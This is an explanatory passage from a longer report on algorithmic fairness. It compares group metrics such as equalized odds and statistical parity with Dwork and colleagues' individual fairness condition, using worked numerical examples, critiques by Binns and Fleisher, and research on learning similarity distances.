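The method also assumes that the recorded groups and outcomes are correct. It assigns an infinite distance to any change in either, so every population within a finite distance has the same group sizes and base rates as the sample. It therefore doesn't cover the fall in base rates that Amsterdam could have expected, and it can't detect biased labels. Auditors who also expect base rates to change could combine the method with Asiaee and Aryan's formulas by finding the worst true and false positive rates within distance δ, then recalculating the metric for different base rates.

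### Corrected models at new hospitals

Medical imaging provides broader evidence than a single city's pilot. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied models that detect disease in X-rays and in images of skin and eyes. The models partly relied on signs of a patient's demographic group as a shortcut to a diagnosis. Correcting for these shortcuts reduced fairness gaps on images from the original source, but the models with the best balance of fairness and accuracy on those images often lost that advantage on images from other sources. Models whose internal representations contained less information about patients' demographic groups tended to be fairer in new settings.

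Kapash and colleagues' results were more encouraging, since subgroup corrections kept much of their benefit when the models were used on new populations. But the study measured whether predicted risks were right on average in each subgroup, not whether error rates were equal, and its models used medical records. Corrections to imaging models may be harder to transfer, because a different scanner can change how the same disease appears in an image, which breaks the assumption under which equalized odds would still hold in a new setting. A hospital that buys a corrected imaging model would therefore need to compare error rates again on its own patients, with enough of them in each group to distinguish a bias that has returned from chance variation.

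## Equal rates, unequal treatment of similar people: the individual fairness proposal

A hospital's model may not treat similar patients alike, even if its error rates are equal in two groups of patients. In *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011), Dwork, Hardt and colleagues therefore proposed individual fairness, which compares people instead of groups.

### Unfair systems with equal selection rates

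Dwork and colleagues describe three systems that satisfy statistical parity but are plainly unfair to individuals. In the first, a firm invites equal shares of minority and majority applicants to interview but deliberately picks unqualified people from the minority. When these applicants interview badly, the firm cites their record to justify discriminating in future.

The second system fails because it ignores group membership. Suppose the most talented minority students go into engineering, while the most talented majority students go into finance. A firm that recruits equal shares of both groups from finance will miss the best minority candidates.

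In the third case, an advertiser shows an ad to equal shares of two groups. It picks people in one group who are likely to want the product and people in the other who are very unlikely to want it, so nearly all the customers come from the first group.

The first firm would violate equalized odds, which Hardt and colleagues proposed later, because qualified minority applicants are less likely to get an interview than qualified majority applicants. The criterion would allow a firm to invite half the qualified applicants from each group but always leave out the best half in one group.

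### The formal condition

Let d(x, y) be the distance between two people for the task, from 0 for no relevant difference to 1 for a very large one. Let M(x) be person x's chance of a positive decision. Individual fairness then requires, for every pair of people,

|M(x) − M(y)| ≤ d(x, y)

Mathematicians call this a Lipschitz condition. *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?* (Fleisher, 2021) describes two college applicants from the same school with similar grades and test scores. One comes from a less wealthy family, but the college considers wealth irrelevant, so the distance between them is only 0.01. If the software gives one a 90% chance of admission and the other 70%, the difference is 20 times what the condition allows.

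A bank can choose whichever rule suits it best among those that meet the condition. Such a rule always exists, because giving everyone the same chance qualifies. Dwork and colleagues didn't want to rely on the bank's good faith, so they expected an outside body, such as a regulator, to set and publish the distances.

The condition is about chances because yes-or-no rules nearly always break it. Suppose applicants have scores from 0 to 100, and the distance between two people is the difference in their scores divided by 100. A cutoff of 50 accepts applicants who score 50 and refuses those who score 49, although they are only 0.01 apart. Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues, in *What’s Individual about Individual Fairness?*, point out that when people's characteristics vary continuously, the only yes-or-no rules that satisfy the condition give everyone the same answer.

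A lottery in which each person's percentage chance of acceptance equals their score satisfies the condition, but it rejects 30% of the people who score 70 at random. The regulator could reduce the role of luck by treating a 10-point difference as a distance of 1. The chance of acceptance could then rise from 0% at a score of 45 to 100% at 55, but the condition would no longer limit how differently two people 10 points apart are treated.

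### When similar treatment brings equal rates

Dwork and colleagues also work out how far two groups' selection rates can differ under an individually fair rule. If no two people are more than 1 apart, the largest possible gap equals the earthmover distance between the groups, which is the smallest average distance that one group's scores would have to move to match the other group's distribution.

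Suppose half of group A score 50 and half score 70, while half of group B score 40 and half score 60. Distance is again the score difference divided by 100. Raising every score in B by 10 points would make the two groups' scores match, so the earthmover distance between them is 0.1 and their selection rates can differ by at most 10 percentage points. The lottery reaches this limit, with rates of 60% for A and 50% for B. If everyone in A scored 90 and everyone in B scored 20, the rates could differ by as much as 70 percentage points.

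Individual fairness therefore brings near-parity only when the groups are already similar under the chosen measure. Dwork and colleagues illustrate the opposite case with advertisements for loans. With 1,000 people, their example looks like this:

| | Minority | Majority |
|---|---|---|
| Lower credit score | 90 | 90 |
| Higher credit score | 10 | 810 |

The measure puts people with lower credit scores very far from people with higher ones. The condition then allows a bank to show its better offer only to people with higher scores, who make up 10% of the minority and 90% of the majority. A hostile bank could also show everyone else a message designed to drive them away. It would lose 90% of the minority and only 10% of the majority without breaking the condition.

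Requiring statistical parity as well leaves the bank almost no choice. Let c₀ and c₁ be the chances of seeing the better offer with a lower and a higher credit score. Parity requires

0.9c₀ + 0.1c₁ = 0.1c₀ + 0.9c₁

which is true only if c₀ = c₁, so the bank would have to ignore credit scores.

Dwork and colleagues' solution, "fair affirmative action", keeps the condition within each group but relaxes it between groups. It matches minority members to majority members so that the matches cover the whole majority evenly and the distances between matched people are as small as possible. The bank then treats each minority member like their matches. Here the 10 higher-scoring minority members match higher-scoring majority members. The other 90 match lower-scoring majority members one ninth of the time and higher-scoring ones eight ninths of the time.

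Each of those 90 people has an 89% chance of seeing the better offer, and overall 90% of each group sees it. A majority member with the same lower credit score never sees it. The method prevents the deliberate choice of unqualified people, because the strongest minority candidates match strong majority candidates. But the method requires everyone's group label, and Dwork and colleagues left the case of overlapping groups to future work.

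### Same score, different answer

Ordinary group corrections produce the same kind of complaint. Suppose a bank scores 100 applicants from each of two groups:

| Score | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 40 | 10 |
| 60 | 30 | 30 |
| 40 | 20 | 30 |
| 20 | 10 | 30 |

With a cutoff of 60 for everyone, the bank accepts 70% of A and 40% of B. It can equalize the rates by lowering the cutoff for B to 40. The 30 people in B who score 40 then get loans, while the 20 people in A with the same score do not. If the score contains everything relevant, these people are at distance zero but their chances of getting a loan are 100% and 0%, the largest possible violation of individual fairness.

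Equalized odds can even require different answers within a group. Suppose a firm uses a test that 90% of qualified applicants and 10% of unqualified ones pass in group A, but 70% and 30% pass in group B. Half of each group is qualified. No cutoff can give A the same error rates as B, because the test has only two results. The most accurate way to satisfy equalized odds is to accept everyone in B who passes and use a weighted coin toss in A:

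| | Chance of acceptance in A | Chance of acceptance in B |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the test | 75% | 100% |
| Failed the test | 25% | 0% |

The true positive rate in A is then 0.9 × 75% + 0.1 × 25% = 70%, and the false positive rate is 0.1 × 75% + 0.9 × 25% = 30%, the same as in B. Accuracy in A falls from 90% to 70%, and nobody in B benefits.

Two people in A with the same test result can now get different decisions, but the condition allows this because their chances of acceptance are equal. The difference in those chances between A and B violates the condition. A person who passes the test is 90% likely to be qualified if they are in A and only 70% likely if they are in B, yet the person in A has the lower chance of acceptance.

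### Corrections that make outcomes depend on luck

A correction can also introduce chance without an explicit coin toss. Training software makes random choices that depend on a starting number, the seed. Changing the seed gives a slightly different model that is usually about as accurate. In *Arbitrariness Lies Beyond the Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, Long, Hsu and colleagues (2023) trained ten models with different seeds, applied standard group fairness corrections to each, and checked whether each person still got the same prediction from every model.

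In one test, models trained with different random seeds predicted the performance of American high-school students. Before correction, the models mostly agreed. After correction, they were fairer by equalized odds and only slightly less accurate, but they gave consistent predictions for only about half of the students. For 20% of students, the models were split almost evenly.

Another test used 50,000 records from Brazil's college entrance exam. Correction reduced the average gap between racial groups in true and false positive rates from 28 percentage points to 4, while accuracy fell from 67% to 66%. With two of the correction methods, scores became more consistent for half of the people and much less consistent for the rest, which a developer who checked only the gap and the accuracy would have missed.

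Long and colleagues use an example to show how a stricter fairness requirement can leave more models to choose from. Suppose the most accurate cutoff is zero, but it produces a gap of 15 points and the limit is 10. One cutoff below zero and another above it may both meet the limit with equal accuracy. Whether a person between the two cutoffs is accepted then depends on which one the developer picks. In theory, if ten models each make mistakes about a different tenth of every group, they all have equal accuracy across groups, yet for every person at least one model disagrees with the others.

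A third correction method caused less disagreement, producing models that agreed on about 90% of the people in the Brazilian data. Averaging the scores of several corrected models also reduced disagreement, but it took 30 models on the Brazilian data and 17 on the American data to bring it back to its level before correction. The averaged models stayed fair in these tests, though Long and colleagues have not proved that they always will, and training 30 copies of a large model would be expensive.

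These results show that a student's rejection may have no better explanation than an arbitrary number chosen during training. They don't show that the corrected models break the Lipschitz condition, because an organisation normally uses one finished model, which gives identical people identical scores.

Later work suggests focusing corrections on uncertain cases. *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* (2024) cites several studies in which arbitrariness fell more heavily on some demographic groups than on others. In another study it cites, correcting only the cases where models disagreed was enough to remove the bias, and in another, declining to predict the most uncertain cases made results noticeably fairer. Newer group fairness methods still involve chance. Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026), in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, describe two general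 approaches that both produce randomized classifiers.

### Binns's reply: the conflict is about what scores mean

Binns (2019), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, argues that the two kinds of fairness don't conflict in principle. People disagree about why groups have different scores, and each view has both an individual and a group measure to match:

| Why the groups differ | Individual measure | Group measure |
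|---|---|---|
| Personal choices | Distances based on raw scores | Equal calibration |
| Unjust conditions | Distances adjusted for group | Statistical parity |

Suppose a college concludes that disadvantage lowers one group's scores on the SAT, an American admissions test, by an average of 100 points. It can then treat a score of 1500 in that group as similar to 1600 in the other. Dwork and colleagues had already suggested adjustments of this kind. An applicant from the other group who loses a place to someone with a lower raw score may still object, but the underlying disagreement is about whether the 100-point adjustment is right.

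In the bank example, adding 20 points to every score in group B and using a cutoff of 60 for everyone gives the same decisions as the two separate cutoffs. But applicants from A and B who both have a raw score of 40 are 20 points apart after the adjustment, so giving them different decisions no longer violates individual fairness.

The choice between the rows comes before the choice between the columns, as Binns argues, but the measures in a row are not interchangeable. A loan score that gives every woman the average risk for women is calibrated, yet it can give a woman and a man with the same repayment record different scores. Binns thinks this is unlikely in practice, but equal calibration doesn't rule it out. Most real gaps also probably have mixed causes, so someone must decide how many points to add. Binns acknowledges that the assumptions behind such decisions are hard to establish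 and open to challenge.

In some problems, a decision-maker can use one rule for everyone and still get equal rates. Ryzhov, Carlsson and Zhu (2025), in *Individual and group fairness in geographical partitioning*, drew service districts for part of Los Angeles with 78 school district offices and seven demographic groups. Each district had the same demographic mix as the whole area, and a person's assignment depended only on where they lived. Travel costs rose significantly for every group, including disadvantaged ones. Their definition of individual fairness differs from Dwork and colleagues' because it requires only that the rule ignore group membership, so neighbours on opposite sides of a boundary still go to different offices.

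### Fleisher's objections

Fleisher argues that treating similar people similarly isn't enough for fairness. A college that rejects everyone meets this condition, but capable applicants can still complain. A court also meets it if it takes an individually fair risk score and raises everyone's score by the same large amount. Rejecting everyone also satisfies statistical parity and equalized odds, so the college example gives no reason to prefer group metrics. The court example gives a better reason, because a calibration test would show that the raised scores no longer match how often people reoffend.

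*Gerrymandering Individual Fairness* (2023) proves that someone predicting scores can manipulate them while still satisfying individual fairness. It also argues that some choices of distance metric make the requirement very weak.

A more damaging objection is that the distances contain the moral judgments that the definition was supposed to supply. Fleisher compares two colleges. One favours white applicants because racism on campus and in the job market makes them more likely to succeed. The other treats a Black applicant with an SAT score of 1250 as similar to a white applicant with 1400, to make up for bias in the test and unequal access to preparation. Each college can define distances under which it treats similar people similarly. Anyone who says that only the first is unfair must already know which uses of race are fair. Ben-David and colleagues likewise say that the definition "outsources"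 the problem to whoever sets the distances.

Fleisher also doubts that a single number can always express how similar people are. Suppose an admissions committee can't decide between Bridget, who volunteers for charity, and Claire, who wins science competitions. Claire retakes the SAT and gains 20 points, but the committee still can't decide. If A is the ideal applicant and C⁺ is Claire with her new score, Fleisher represents this as

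d(A, B) = d(A, C)

d(A, B) = d(A, C⁺)

d(A, C⁺) < d(A, C)

No three numbers can satisfy all of these. The argument is logically sound, but it depends on treating indecision as exact equality. The condition only limits how far chances may differ, so a college could use rough distances and lose little. A measure that put Claire 0.01 closer to the ideal after her retake would barely affect anyone's chances.

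Fleisher still treats a clear violation of individual fairness as evidence of unfairness, and he recommends using the condition together with group metrics.

### Learning the distances from people's judgments

Researchers have tried to obtain the distances by asking people. In *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness*, Ilvento (2019) estimates them by asking a limited number of questions of an expert, who is assumed to have no explicit biases. Most of the questions are comparisons, such as "is Ann more like Bea or Cat?", and the expert must answer all of these correctly. A few are about the actual distance between two people.

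Olson, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models*, use only comparisons and allow mistakes. They assume that the probability of answering "Bea" is

exp(d²(Ann, Cat)) / [exp(d²(Ann, Bea)) + exp(d²(Ann, Cat))]

If the squared distances are 1 to Bea and 2 to Cat, experts answer "Bea" 73% of the time. If the distances are equal, they answer with each name half the time. The algorithm makes a first estimate from all the answers, then adjusts the weights of individual characteristics and combinations of them to make the observed answers as likely as possible. Olson and colleagues prove that the estimate approaches the true distances as the number of people grows. In their experiments, a classifier that was fair under the estimated distances was similarly fair under the true ones.

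The proof assumes that there is one true set of distances and that experts' mistakes are random. Fleisher objects that human biases are often systematic. If most experts see a Black applicant with a score of 1400 as comparable to a white applicant with 1350, collecting more answers will only reinforce the algorithm's wrong estimate of the distance between them.

Other researchers ask for less information about who is similar. *Operationalizing Individual Fairness with Pairwise Fair Representations* (2019) has people say only which pairs of individuals are equally deserving, and treats their answers as subjective and incomplete. *An Empirical Study on Learning Fairness Metrics for COMPAS Data* (2019) suggests that existing judgments of single cases may be easier to use than new comparisons. *Which Demographic Features Are Relevant for Individual Fairness Evaluation* (2025) starts with proposed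 measures of similarity for American reoffending scores and tests them against people's judgments. Crowdworkers see two defendants whom a measure rates as very similar but whose risk scores are far apart. If they judge the difference fair, the measure probably omits something relevant or includes something it shouldn't.

Communities may also disagree about who is similar. Shah (2026), in *Elicited Adaptation*, calculates how much scores must change when a system moves from one community's standard to another's. In one example, scaled up here to whole numbers, four people have scores of 0, 4, 8 and 12. The old standard lets neighbouring scores differ by up to 4. One possible new standard requires the first two scores to be within 2 of each other, and the last two as well. Another requires only the second and third scores to be within 2 of each other.

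| Standards the scores must meet | New scores | Largest change |
|---|---|---|
| First new standard only | 1, 3, 9, 11 | 1 |
| First new standard and the old one | 2, 4, 8, 10 | 2 |
| Both new standards | 3, 5, 7, 9 | 3 |

A developer who doesn't know which of two new standards will apply, and so meets both, must change scores three times as much as one who knows. With n people, the factor can be as high as n − 1. Finding out what a community wants before adjusting a model can therefore preserve much more of its information.

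### What replaces the group labels

The individual fairness condition itself needs no list of groups, no racial categories and no minimum group size, so it would avoid many of the difficulties in New York's hiring audits and the American tax study. Subgroup fairness and multicalibration still need a list of attributes or groups. Proving a violation of individual fairness also takes less evidence. Ben-David and colleagues show that two people are enough, whereas no fixed number of cases can establish a gap between group averages.

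The condition is also less sensitive to changes in the population. If it holds for every possible pair of people, it still holds when the mix of applicants changes. Taturyan and colleagues show that individual fairness is equivalent to a model's stability when one person's characteristics change slightly, while statistical parity is equivalent to its stability when the groups' shares of the population change.

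Instead of group labels, an auditor needs a defensible measure of how similar any two people are. A thousand applicants make 499,500 pairs, far too many for experts to judge one by one. The auditor also needs to know each person's chance of acceptance, because if a system uses a lottery, two similar applicants can have the same chance and get different results. And when two similar people are treated differently, the fairness condition alone doesn't identify which of them was wronged. Ben-David and colleagues consider this a serious gap for anyone bringing a legal complaint.

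Individual fairness often still requires group labels. A college can't add 100 points for disadvantage without knowing who belongs to the disadvantaged group, so errors in recorded race would become errors in the distances between applicants. Shah points out that if the distances apply only within each community, individual fairness allows a model to give everyone in one community a score of zero and everyone in another a score of one. Checking learned distances for racial bias also requires data on race.

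Individual fairness is not widely used because the distances it needs are missing, as Olson and colleagues acknowledge. But auditors can already do a more limited check by looking for pairs of applicants whom nearly everyone would consider equivalent, such as two people with the same qualifications and experience, and investigating any difference in their scores. This would expose some arbitrary decisions that group averages hide, without requiring agreement on how similar other applicants are.
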